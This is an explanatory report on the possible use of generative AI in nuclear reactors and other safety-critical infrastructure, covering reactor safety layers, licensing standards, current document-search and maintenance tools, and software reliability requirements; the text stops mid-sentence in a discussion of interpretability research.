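# Generative AI in Nuclear Reactors and Other Safety-Critical Infrastructure: What Assurance Would Require and What Stands in the Way

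## Background on reactor safety and generative models

Generative models are machine-learning programs that produce text, code, images or control commands by predicting likely output. The most familiar are large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly from text and drive chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM picks its words partly by chance, so two people who ask it the same question may get different answers. That does little harm in an office, but an error in a nuclear reactor, power grid or waterworks could release radiation or black out a region. The owners of these facilities may rely on software for safety only after showing, with evidence that others can check, that it fails rarely enough. They would need such evidence for an LLM despite the element of chance in its answers.

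### Reactor safety in layers

A power reactor splits atoms to make heat, which produces steam that turns a turbine. One danger is that the chain reaction can produce heat faster than the cooling water carries it away. The other is that the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive. Operators cannot switch off this decay heat, which just after shutdown is about 6 or 7 per cent of full power. In a large reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is roughly 200 megawatts.

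The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists three fundamental safety functions: controlling the chain reaction, removing heat from the fuel, and confining radioactive material (with shielding against its radiation). More generally, a safety function is anything the plant must do to prevent or limit an accident.

Two separate sets of equipment affect these functions. The normal control system keeps power, pressure and water levels near their targets from minute to minute. The protection system compares measurements with fixed limits and usually takes no action. When a measurement crosses its limit, the system shuts the reactor down by sending control rods into the core (a "trip") and starts emergency cooling. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint, non-binding paper by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's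 Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), uses the protection system as its example of automation. The paper uses "automation" to mean following rules written in advance, and "autonomy" to mean the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. Much of the appeal of generative models lies in autonomy rather than in the automation on which reactor protection relies.

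A loss of feedwater shows when each safety layer acts. Feedwater is the water that the plant pumps into its steam generators, where it boils, removing heat from the reactor's coolant. Suppose the main feedwater pumps stop.

1. The control system starts a standby pump, if there is one, or cuts power to match the remaining flow.
2. If the water level in the steam generators keeps falling, the protection system trips the reactor. The chain reaction stops within seconds.
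3. Auxiliary feedwater pumps start automatically and carry away the decay heat. Some of them run on steam, so that they work without electricity.
4. If those pumps fail as well, operators can inject water directly into the reactor coolant system and let the hot water out through relief valves.
5. If that fails, the core boils dry, overheats and melts, and the last thing between the fuel and the public is the containment, the steel and concrete structure around the reactor.

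The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with a loss of feedwater, and the reactor tripped as designed. It was damaged afterwards because a relief valve stuck open and operators, misled by instrument readings, cut back the emergency cooling.

Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. In a 2024 safety report, the IAEA describes it as five consecutive, independent levels of protection, all of which would have to fail before anyone came to harm. In the feedwater case, level 1 is sound design and normal control, level 2 is detection and the trip, and level 3 includes auxiliary feedwater. Direct injection belongs to level 3 or level 4, depending on which of two national conventions is used. Level 4 includes containment, and level 5 is the emergency response after a significant release. The IAEA also counts physical barriers: the fuel material, its metal cladding, the coolant system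 boundary, and the containment.

All of this depends on the failures being independent. Suppose a protection system has four channels, each with its own sensor and electronics, and trips the reactor when at least two of them signal for it. The IAEA's glossary calls this kind of voting "coincidence". If each channel misses one in 1,000 events that require a trip, and the misses are unrelated, the trip fails only when at least three channels miss together, which happens in about four in a billion such events. Now suppose that 1 per cent of the misses have a cause that disables all four channels at once, such as a wrong setting or a bug in shared software. The trip then fails in about one in 100,000 events, some 2,500 times as often. Adding a fifth identical channel would hardly help, because the same cause would disable it too.

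A common-cause failure occurs when one fault or condition disables several supposedly independent channels. The usual guard against it is diversity, which ONR's *Glossary of terms* defines as two or more systems that perform the same function but differ in their attributes. Four copies of one language model would provide very little diversity. Sampling might occasionally make their answers differ, but errors from training would be the same in all four. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC raise a related concern about AI systems common to several reactor sites.

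Both control and protection equipment belong to operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, also applies the term to dams, wastewater treatment and traffic control. A power grid has its own protective devices, relays that disconnect a line when its current goes out of bounds, but it has no obvious safe state. A reactor operator in doubt can usually trip the reactor and cool it, whereas disconnecting a line pushes its load onto neighbouring lines, which can turn a local fault into a regional blackout.

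### Who must convince whom

The licensee, the company that holds the operating licence, must demonstrate that it controls the risks of its plant and explain how. The regulator judges whether the demonstration is good enough, but does not have to prove the plant unsafe. A vendor's test scores for an AI model therefore have little value until the licensee has turned them into evidence about a stated use in its own plant. The licensee is responsible for that evidence, no matter who built the model.

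*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, lists the stages of nuclear licensing as site and design review, construction, commissioning and operation, continuing oversight, and decommissioning, with an authorisation at the end of each. Guerra and Khlaaf write as critics of AI in nuclear licensing, so their judgements of particular products need some care, but their outline of the procedure follows the regulators' own texts. They also insist that the purpose of the paperwork is to ensure that the people responsible for a risk understand and control it. Even a document without errors can fail that purpose if nobody at the licensee could defend it.

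The standard of proof differs between countries. In the United States, the applicant must provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection to public health and safety". This standard sets no numerical threshold and does not require certainty. Detailed rules spell out what it requires, including a list of what the safety analysis report in a licence application must contain. Guerra and Khlaaf summarise the NRC's approach as asking what can go wrong, how likely it is, what the consequences would be and what performance the plant needs.

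Britain sets goals and gives the licensee more freedom in how to meet them. ONR's principles require an "effective understanding and control of the hazards" through systematic assessment. The licensee responds with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The licensee must also show that it has reduced risks as low as reasonably practicable, which in British law means reducing them until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

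Both regulators expect accident analysis, probabilistic risk assessment and defence in depth, so the contrast between them is easy to overstate. For a new technology, it probably matters most at the start. An American applicant begins from rules and standards written for conventional equipment, and must show that the AI system meets them or that an alternative is as good. A British licensee has more freedom in building its argument, but fewer set rules and standards to cite when the regulator questions a step.

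Four words recur in these discussions, and press releases tend to mix them up.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Justified confidence, from evidence others can check, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | The whole argument for trusting a pressure sensor to trip the reactor |
| Qualification | A demonstration that an item can do its job under the conditions it will meet | Tests of the sensor in heat, steam, radiation and earthquake shaking |
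| Certification | A formal statement by a competent body that something meets a named standard or set of rules | A certificate that the sensor's electronics conform to a functional-safety standard |
| Licensing | Legal permission from the regulator for a plant or activity, with conditions | The licence of the plant in which the sensor works |

Qualification and certification contribute to assurance, but neither is enough to establish it. A certificate may cover a use quite different from the proposed one, and a certificate for an AI vendor's management procedures would give a regulator almost no evidence about whether the model's output is correct. A licence covers a plant or an activity, so a company that calls its model "licensed for nuclear use" is probably describing something else, such as a software contract. The amount of evidence an item needs depends on its safety class, a grade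 engineers assign according to how much safety depends on the item.

### How a language model produces an answer

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, a large neural network computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, often 100,000 tokens or more. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

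The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until it draws a token that marks the end. The temperature, $T$, is a setting that controls how random the draw is.

Suppose the text so far ends "after the trip, the valve should be", and only three continuations have scores high enough to matter: "open" with 4, "closed" with 2 and "checked" with 1. At $T = 1$ their probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 per cent, so the model writes "closed" in roughly one run out of nine. The probability of "closed" falls to just under 2 per cent at $T = 0.5$ and rises to 23 per cent at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the model picks the highest-scoring token every time.

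Turning the temperature down therefore only makes the output more repeatable, and small numerical differences can still change it. Had "closed" scored highest, the model would print "closed" on almost every run. The 84 per cent measures how well "open" continues the text, given what the network learned in training. It is not the probability that the valve should be open, because no step of the calculation involves the valve. This is how a model can produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or have no support in the sources. CISA and its partners note that engineers usually build in randomness so that the same input does not always give the same response.

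Developers first train the network to predict the next token across very large collections of text, then adjust it with examples and rewards to make its answers more useful. Many current models also write out a long stretch of working before they answer, generating it token by token, as they do the answer.

Two additions to generative models matter for industrial use, and the first is retrieval. General training text contains little about any one plant's procedures, so a search program finds passages in the plant's own documents that resemble the question and adds them to the model's input. The user can then check the answer against these passages. However, the search may miss the right passage or return an outdated revision, and the model may misstate the right passage even when the search finds it.

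The second is tool use. The model writes a command in an agreed format, such as a database query or a calculation, and other software executes it and returns the result as text. A system in which the model chooses and carries out actions this way is called an AI agent. Tools can remove some errors. A calculator gets the arithmetic right, for example, though the model still chooses the numbers that go into it. But tools can also make an error more serious. A wrong token that would otherwise produce only a wrong sentence, which somebody may catch, could open a circuit breaker if the model is connected to a tool that controls one.

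### Predictive machine learning

Much of what the nuclear industry calls AI is predictive rather than generative. A predictive model takes a fixed set of measurements, such as temperatures, flows or vibrations, and returns a number (the expected bearing temperature) or a category ("normal" or "abnormal"). The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in September 2025, traces research on AI and machine learning in the industry back several decades, though LLMs are a recent addition. The publication's classic examples are condition monitoring with neural networks, fault diagnosis and the timing of maintenance.

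One of the agency's cases is a model that predicts moisture carryover, the amount of water that leaves a boiling water reactor with the steam. Too much of it damages the turbine and raises the radiation dose to workers. Operators use the predictions to plan core reloads and to schedule operations during a cycle. Such a model is comparatively easy to judge because the plant can later measure the moisture and compare it with the prediction. The inputs are known, the output is one quantity, and a trained model of this kind normally gives the same output for the same input. An LLM that drafts a maintenance procedure is harder to judge because no single measurement can check its output, and the range of questions people may ask it has no clear limit.

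Predictive models and LLMs also tend to be used in different parts of an industrial network. CISA and its partners sort AI uses by the Purdue model, a common scheme that divides these networks into levels, from field devices at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, close to the equipment, and LLMs at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant.

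Predictive models are not inherently safe either. The IAEA points out that the internal workings of any deep neural network are hard to inspect, so developers have to judge it by its performance and other indirect methods. LLMs add to the difficulty because hardly any plant owner could train one from scratch. Most would adapt a model whose training data they cannot fully see and whose behaviour is harder to predict. Even advice about non-nuclear equipment can affect the safety systems. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe a hypothetical AI system that analyses maintenance data and recommends less maintenance on the turbine side of a plant. This leads to more unnecessary turbine trips, each of which can cause a reactor trip and place an avoidable demand on the protection system.

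## Where generative AI is used or proposed in plants

In the turbine example, the AI system is not connected to any equipment, and its mistake affects the reactor because maintenance planners accept its advice. Nearly all the generative AI now used in nuclear plants has a similarly indirect or more indirect role, finding and drafting documents for people who then decide what to do. No generative model is known to perform a safety function in a commercial reactor.

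The table orders the main uses by how directly an error could affect the plant. "In service" means that staff use the tool in their work, whether or not anyone has shown it to be reliable.

| Use | What the system reads | What it writes | Who or what acts on the output | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | Procedures, regulations, accounts of past events | Answers and summaries with citations | The employee who asked | In service |
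| Sorting of defect reports | Workers' reports of problems | A category or priority | Staff who schedule repairs | In service |
| Drafting | Design records, procedures, earlier evaluations | Draft evaluations, work plans and applications | The engineer who reviews and signs | In service for some documents |
| Simulator training | Simulator data, training material | Scenarios or feedback | Instructors and trainees | On trial |
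| Fault explanation and advice | Sensor data, alarms, maintenance history | A likely cause and a suggested response | Engineers, or operators in the control room | In service for engineers, according to one vendor; in research for operators |
| Supervisory control | Live plant data | Targets for ordinary controllers | The control system, with or without an operator's approval | Proposed |
| Direct control | Live plant data | Commands to rods, pumps and valves | The equipment itself | Research in simulation |

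### Document search

The most widely available tool is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). Atomic Canyon (2026), the Californian start-up that built it, opened it to North American nuclear plants in August 2026 after a six-month pilot. Three industry bodies took part: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which plant owners share experience and inspect one another; EPRI, a research institute; and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), a trade association.

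Two parts of NIVA are in service. The Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions from industry-wide documents. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* lists these as NRC guides and technical reports, NEI guidance, INPO standards and EPRI reports. The Operating Experience Assistant searches accounts of past events but does not control equipment. An engineer whose pump has stopped on low oil pressure could ask it whether other plants have seen the same fault, read the summary, and follow its citations to the original reports before deciding what to do.

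Much of this system is not generative. Atomic Canyon's own models, called FERMI, are sentence embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a long list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software does the same to the user's question and looks for the closest passages. The usual measure of closeness between a question $q$ and a passage $d$ is the cosine of the angle between their lists, treated as vectors:

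$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means a close match, so "AFW pump did not start" can match "failure of auxiliary feedwater on demand" although the two share no words. A separate LLM then writes the answer from the retrieved passages. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*, the company trained FERMI on about 53 million pages of NRC records because commercial models had struggled with nuclear jargon. The company's head of engineering, Richard Klafter, told the laboratory that it built the retrieval model first because LLMs hallucinate when they receive the wrong content.

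Better retrieval removes one source of error, but similarity of meaning is the wrong test for some questions. Revisions 11 and 12 of a procedure may differ by a single pressure setting, and the vectors used to compare them will then be almost identical. Only the plant's document-control records can show which revision is in force, so the search software has to use those records too.

"Fleetwide" describes who may use NIVA, but how much they use it is less clear. An October 2026 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), said that nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI that year and most had accepted. That count includes products other than NIVA, and a plant can accept a tool that few of its engineers use.

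Neutron, the forerunner of NIVA, searches the records of a single plant. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) announced in November 2024 that it would install the software, made by Atomic Canyon, at Diablo Canyon, California's last operating nuclear plant. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) reports that Neutron runs on eight Nvidia H100 processors at the plant. Business Insider's *California's last nuclear power plant has turned to AI* (2026) reports that the main rollout began in July 2025 and that all 1,300 workers had access by the autumn. They use it to search the plant's more than 9,000 operating and maintenance procedures, along with past design changes and regulatory requirements.

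A wrong answer from Neutron about the position of a valve at Diablo Canyon could go straight into a work plan for that valve, whereas a wrong answer from NIVA about industry guidance would probably go through several more checks before it affected any equipment. The business is also moving toward tools with access to plant records. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* describes a business model in which NIVA leads to more plant-specific contracts.

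### Sorting defect reports

Nuclear workers file a condition report on anything that looks wrong, from a crack in the sidewalk to a fault in the reactor, to use IEEE Spectrum's examples. Someone then has to decide which reports concern safety equipment, how urgent each one is, and who should deal with it. Nuclearn, an Arizona company founded in 2021, sells software for this. According to Sacra's investor research in *Nuclearn Moves Plant Work Forward*, its products connect to plants' maintenance databases to classify condition reports and draft engineering evaluations.

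Choosing a category from a fixed list is a predictive task, even if an LLM does it. The plant can compare the model's choices with those of experienced staff, report by report, so sorting is easier to measure than open-ended question answering. Nuclearn also has its own generative model, Gamma2. *Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations* (Oxford, 2025) describes it as an LLM with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Any assurance evidence a plant offered would have to include how Nuclearn divides the work between Gamma2 and simpler classifiers.

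Errors in sorting can also be harder to notice than errors in search, where the user at least knows what question they asked. Suppose a technician reports a faint oil smell near a standby pump and the software files the report as housekeeping. The pump is idle, so nothing goes wrong that day, and the people who would have recognised an early bearing fault never see the report. The fault shows up at the next test, or when the plant needs the pump. The order of the table therefore indicates how errors propagate but is a poor guide to how serious they are.

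Electricity grids are a close comparison. In 2025 the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, announced a pilot of Genie, a generative tool made by Open Access Technology International, to read outage reports. These are notices that a line or generator is or will be out of service. Grid engineers use them to track the state of the network, so a missed or misread report can lead them to plan power flows over a disconnected line. As at a nuclear plant, the model processes text while people run the system. But grid staff may have less time to catch a mistake, because a grid has to balance supply and demand continuously.

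### Drafting maintenance plans and engineering documents

Drafting is generative in the full sense because the output is text that did not exist in the plant's records. For example, Nuclearn's software drafts engineering evaluations, one of which might conclude that a pump with slightly raised vibration can stay in service until the next refuelling. The model assembles the history and the argument, and an engineer reviews, corrects and signs the document. Southern Nuclear, which operates the Vogtle, Hatch and Farley plants, uses AI agents built on Microsoft's Copilot. Which systems an agent may write to matters a great deal. An agent that can only save a draft is little different from a chatbot, but one that can release a work order belongs higher in the table, even if the underlying model is the same.

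AI has also been tested for drafting licensing documents. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* (Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues, Idaho National Laboratory, 2025) studies its use in drafting requests to amend a plant's licence. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* describes a trial that produced a 208-page application document.

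Jordan Tyman, who directs the AI project at Diablo Canyon, told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that the plant next wants to use its search tool to develop procedures, training and assessments. Procedures deserve more caution than most documents because technicians are trained to follow them step by step. A reader may reject a weak argument in an evaluation, but a procedure with two steps in the wrong order will usually lead to the wrong action each time someone follows it until it is corrected.

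### Simulator training

Nuclearn and GSE Solutions, a maker of plant simulators, are trying out generative AI in simulator training for control-room operators. The simulators reproduce the panels of the operators' own plant and behave as the reactor would. An instructor chooses a starting condition and inserts faults, the crew responds, and a debriefing follows.

In simulator training, a generative model could draft scenarios, answer trainees' questions or summarise what the crew did. The simulator computes pressures and temperatures from physical equations, and there is no reason to replace those with text prediction. Because the simulator is separate from the model, an instructor can use its log to check the model's claims, such as that the crew restored feedwater after four minutes.

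A generative model's errors in simulator training can mislead trainees, though they cannot damage a reactor directly. If the model's explanation of an alarm is wrong and the instructor does not correct it, everyone in the session may carry the mistake into the real control room years later. Simulators are still an attractive place to try such tools, because a plant can run the same simulated accident with and without the model's help and compare what the crews do.

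### Explaining faults and giving advice

Nuclearn (2026) launched Equipment AI in July, bringing generative AI closer to the running plant. The product combines work orders, operator logs, condition reports and design documents with sensor readings from the plant historian, a database of time-stamped measurements. It helps engineers decide whether an alarm is a nuisance or a sign of a real fault. The company says several nuclear plants already use the product and respond to alarms faster.

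This is hard to reconcile with IEEE Spectrum's statement that the Nuclearn and NIVA language models "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Both accounts can be true if "operations" means sending commands to equipment, which Nuclearn does not claim Equipment AI does. But an engineer who dismisses an alarm on the software's advice has made an operational decision, or at least prevented one. If that advice is wrong, only the engineer's judgement can keep a fault from being neglected.

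Nuclearn also does not explain how much of the diagnosis is generative. It says the product "reasons across" measurements over time and written records. A sensible design would use predictive models or physical calculations to analyze the measurements, and an LLM to search the records and write the explanation. The plant could then test the two parts separately. An LLM that interpreted raw sensor trends by itself would need quite different evidence, since it might write a fluent explanation based on a trend that is not in the data.

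NIVA is moving in the same direction with a third assistant, for troubleshooting. Robert Austin of EPRI presented the plan at an NRC symposium in March. His slides, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (2026), describe "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions" and include a warning that every screenshot shows unverified output. Austin scheduled the troubleshooting module for the second quarter of 2026, but at the August launch it was still in development, with a pilot due later in the year. Some delay is unsurprising, because this module would recommend what to do to the plant, while the two assistants already in service mainly retrieve and summarise existing documents.

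A model's advice can concern safety equipment well before any model performs a safety function. Oxford reports that Gamma2 solved a long-standing problem with an auxiliary feedwater pump at a Texas plant. If the report is right, a language model has already influenced work on a pump that matters in an accident. The plant's engineers presumably diagnosed and corrected the fault under their normal procedures, though, so "solved" may overstate the software's role.

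Tools for control room operators are still in research. Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes how Argonne National Laboratory has combined a diagnostic program with explanations from generative AI. Texas A&M University is developing a monitoring assistant. Operators would often have minutes to judge a tool's output, while a maintenance engineer might have days.

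### Supervisory and direct control

A supervisory controller sets targets for conventional controllers to carry out. For example, when demand falls, it might lower the power target from 100 to 80 per cent, and the conventional controllers would move the rods and adjust the feedwater. A direct controller would issue the rod and valve commands itself. No commercial reactor uses a generative model in either role, but there are official ambitions to use AI in reactor control.

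At an IAEA symposium in December 2025, Rian Bahran, the US Energy Department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, showed a slide projecting less than 5 per cent "human intervention during normal operations", 404 Media reported. He described AI-driven digital twins, which are computer models of a plant updated with live measurements, that would interpret operating data, detect small deviations early and recommend action. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told 404 Media that the slides confirmed a departmental strategy of using generative AI for nuclear purposes, and that their ambitions, which included eliminating human intervention, were more dangerous than those in earlier announcements.

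Khlaaf's concern about the direction seems fair, but the 5 per cent figure is hard to interpret without a definition of what it counts. A conventional feedwater controller that adjusts a valve once a second makes 86,400 adjustments a day, so operators could take more than 4,500 manual actions a day and still account for less than 5 per cent of the total. If the figure covers every control action, existing plants with no AI would probably meet the target easily. If it covers only decisions, such as whether to reduce power or take a pump out of service, meeting the target would radically change how people run reactors.

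The slide is also weak evidence that a generative model would handle control. Digital twins can consist entirely of physical equations and predictive models, and spotting small deviations is condition monitoring, which the industry has studied for decades. An LLM might phrase the recommendations, or it might have no role.

The same mixture appears in PROMETHEUS, a project at Idaho National Laboratory with the chip maker Nvidia. POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* calls it a demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI. It also reports that the Energy Department's wider programme relies on "human-in-the-loop" workflows, in which people check or approve the AI's work, and on surrogate models, fast approximations of slow physical simulations. ExecutiveGov's *INL, NVIDIA Partner to Advance AI-Driven Nuclear Deployment* lists generative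 AI, agentic workflows and digital twins as separate things the partners will develop for design, licensing, construction and operation. Generative models have obvious uses in design and licensing, but the reactor itself could run autonomously on predictive models and conventional controllers, even if a press release describes the whole project as driven by AI.

Remote operation can also be mistaken for a use of generative AI. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports that in September 2026 engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the United States. An ordinary feedback controller can also adjust power automatically, by comparing the measured power with a target and moving a rod to reduce the difference, so such a test is evidence about generative AI only if a generative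 model chose the commands. Researchers have trained language models to write control commands for simulated reactors.

Some of the people selling generative AI to the industry do not expect it to go this far. Trey Lauderdale, chief executive of Atomic Canyon, told IEEE Spectrum that he expected people to stay involved in running nuclear plants for a very long time, because machines should not make decisions that could affect operations (as summarized by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*). He has a commercial reason to reassure cautious customers, but his products are consistent with what he says.

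There is other evidence, besides such assurances, that generative models are absent from safety functions. IEEE Spectrum's statement covers only two suppliers, and plants do not have to announce every piece of software they buy. But an American licensee that wanted to put a language model in its protection system would normally have to ask the NRC to amend its licence, and such requests are usually public, at least in part. A generative model that performed a safety function would therefore be hard to introduce unnoticed in the United States. Outsiders have less evidence about countries that publish less about their reactors.

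## What safety software must show before a reactor relies on it

To use a generative model for a safety function, a licensee would have to satisfy rules that regulators developed for ordinary computer code. In *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software sets out the common position of eleven regulators and technical bodies in nine countries, and states that this position still applies to artificial intelligence. How much evidence a licensee must provide depends on the safety class.

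### Safety classes and software standards

Most countries outside the United States use standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). One of these, IEC 61226, sorts a plant's functions into three categories. In its 2009 edition, category A functions play the principal role in keeping an accident from having unacceptable consequences, category B functions complement them, and category C functions have an auxiliary or indirect role. Tripping the reactor when the steam generators run low on water belongs in category A. Keeping pressure within the range the accident analysis assumes would normally belong in category B, and warning staff of a fire would normally belong in category C.

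Categories apply to functions, and classes apply to the equipment that performs them. Systems that perform category A, B and C functions are normally class 1, 2 and 3 respectively. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for the British regulator's inspectors, tells them to begin with how often the triggering event might happen and how serious the radiological consequences would be.

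IEC 61513 sets requirements for complete systems of every class. For software, IEC 60880 covers category A and IEC 62138 covers categories B and C. Requirements are stricter for class 1 at almost every step. For example, ONR expects a separate department, ideally with different senior managers, to verify class 1 software. For classes 2 and 3, it accepts verification by a competent colleague who did not do the work.

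Most of the language models now in nuclear plants have no safety class, because no safety function depends on them. The same model could need one if it were used differently. Under ONR's cyber security guidance, licensees should count a computer system as important to safety if its information can influence actions that operators must take for safety. An assistant that suggested valve positions during an accident would probably qualify, even though it controlled no equipment.

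### The American rules

US regulations divide equipment more simply, into "safety-related" and not safety-related. Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 sets 18 quality-assurance criteria for safety-related work, including control of designs, documents, purchased items and tests. The design criterion requires someone other than the original designer to check the design.

The engineering criteria come from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). IEEE 603 sets requirements for safety systems, including that no single failure can prevent a protective action. NRC regulations make the 1991 edition of IEEE 603 binding. IEEE 7-4.3.2 adds criteria for computers, such as verification of software and control of the tools used to make it. The NRC endorsed the 2016 edition of that standard, with some qualifications, in its 2023 revision of Regulatory Guide 1.152.

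The NRC also has a policy on common-cause failure in digital systems. Since 1993 it has expected applicants to assume that a software fault could disable every channel of a protection system at once, and to analyse each accident in the safety report on that assumption. If the results are unacceptable, the plant needs a different means of protection that the same fault is unlikely to disable. It also needs displays and manual controls in the control room that are independent of the computers. In 2023 the Commission allowed applicants to use risk assessments to justify other ways of dealing with such failures.

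An applicant who proposed a language model for reactor protection would therefore have to start by analysing accidents in which the model was wrong in all channels at once. Showing that the plant could survive these accidents would satisfy the policy on common-cause failure, but the model, as safety-related equipment, would still have to meet Appendix B and the IEEE criteria.

### How reliable a computer may claim to be

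IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for safety electronics, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that acts only when needed, each level sets a range for the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system does not act when it should. British inspectors link these levels to the nuclear classes.

| Level | Band of pfd | ONR's category and class | Best claim ONR normally accepts |
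|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Category A, class 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Category A, class 1 | Weaker than 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Category B, class 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Category C, class 3 | 1 in 100 |

ONR's current guide, from December 2023, describes a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 as "the best (minimum) that can justifiably be claimed" for a single computer-based safety system. A licensee that claims this figure must use the methods required for SIL 4, the strictest band, although the figure is at the least demanding end of that band. ONR accepts that better software engineering could one day justify a lower figure. The licensee must also have 95 to 99 per cent confidence in the claim, which would take tens of thousands of trials without a failure to establish by testing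 alone.

ONR's default failure rate for a computer system without a special justification is about 3 in 10 demands. ONR warns inspectors against multiplying such rates across systems, because the same software fault might affect several of them. For three separate AI monitors, each credited at the default rate, multiplying would give $0.3^3 = 0.027$, or about 1 in 37. ONR expects a licensee to claim no better than about 1 in 10 for a collection of low-integrity systems as a whole in any one sequence of faults.

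Sizewell B, Britain's newest operating reactor, needed more reliable protection than one computer system can offer, so it also has a secondary system. Together, the two had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. According to ONR, this typically meant 1 in 1,000 for the computerised primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary system. Multiplying these figures is valid only if the systems fail independently, and the argument for independence was that the secondary system used simple hardware. ONR considers it an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems fail independently. It still expects a simple hardware backup in such cases, although it will consider a special case for two different computers.

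### The two-part British demonstration

Because software reliability at these levels is hard to measure, ONR relies mainly on two kinds of evidence, which it calls production excellence and independent confidence-building.

Production excellence concerns how the supplier made the system. The licensee shows that the supplier followed suitable standards from the specification onward, worked under a modern quality-management system and tested every function. Testing continues at the plant, where ONR suggests, as an example, 12 months of trials for a class 1 reactor safety system before active commissioning.

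In independent confidence-building, a team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished software, preferably using different techniques from the supplier's. This examination would normally include static analysis, in which a program checks the source code for errors without running it. The team may also run statistical tests, in which the software responds to simulated demands chosen at random in proportion to how often they would arise in the plant.

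If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the licensee has to correct them, re-examine the production process, establish that similar errors do not remain elsewhere, and repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

This rule would suit a language model poorly, because an independent team would almost certainly find wrong answers even if the developer had done everything well. Those errors would reveal little about whether the training process was sound. The developer could instead predict the error rate for each kind of question in advance, and the independent team could check the prediction. The second part of the demonstration would then seek to confirm a predicted rate of failure, whereas the current procedure looks for an absence of significant failures.

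### Specification and traceability

A conventional trip function can have a complete specification. It might be "trip within one second if the water level is below 20 per cent in at least two of four channels", with further rules for failed sensors. An inspector can then work out what the program should do for any combination of inputs.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultants' report for ONR, explains why AI systems usually lack such a specification. If engineers could state the right output for every input, they could probably write an ordinary program to produce it. Developers instead give a broad requirement, such as "identify people in the image", and the training data serves as the detailed specification. Any errors and omissions in the data therefore become part of the specification.

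No one could write a complete specification for an open-ended task such as advising on an unfamiliar fault, whether a person or a network gave the advice. A complete specification is possible for some narrow tasks. For example, a small network that approximates a known physical calculation can be required to agree with it within 2 per cent over a stated range. Even a language model can have complete requirements for some properties of its output, such as never proposing a power target above 100 per cent.

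Traceability means being able to follow each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it, and back. For class 1 systems, ONR also expects engineers to work backwards from the machine code, the instructions the processor runs, and compare the result with the specification. This catches unwanted code as well as missing code.

A model's developer can trace documents in this way, linking a requirement to a data set, a training run and a test, but this does not link the requirement to particular weights in the network. Lee (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, tried to supply part of that link. He further trained Gemma-3-1b, a small language model from Google, on questions and answers about boiling water reactors. He then looked in the last processing layer for the neurons whose activity had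 changed most, picked six, and switched them off.

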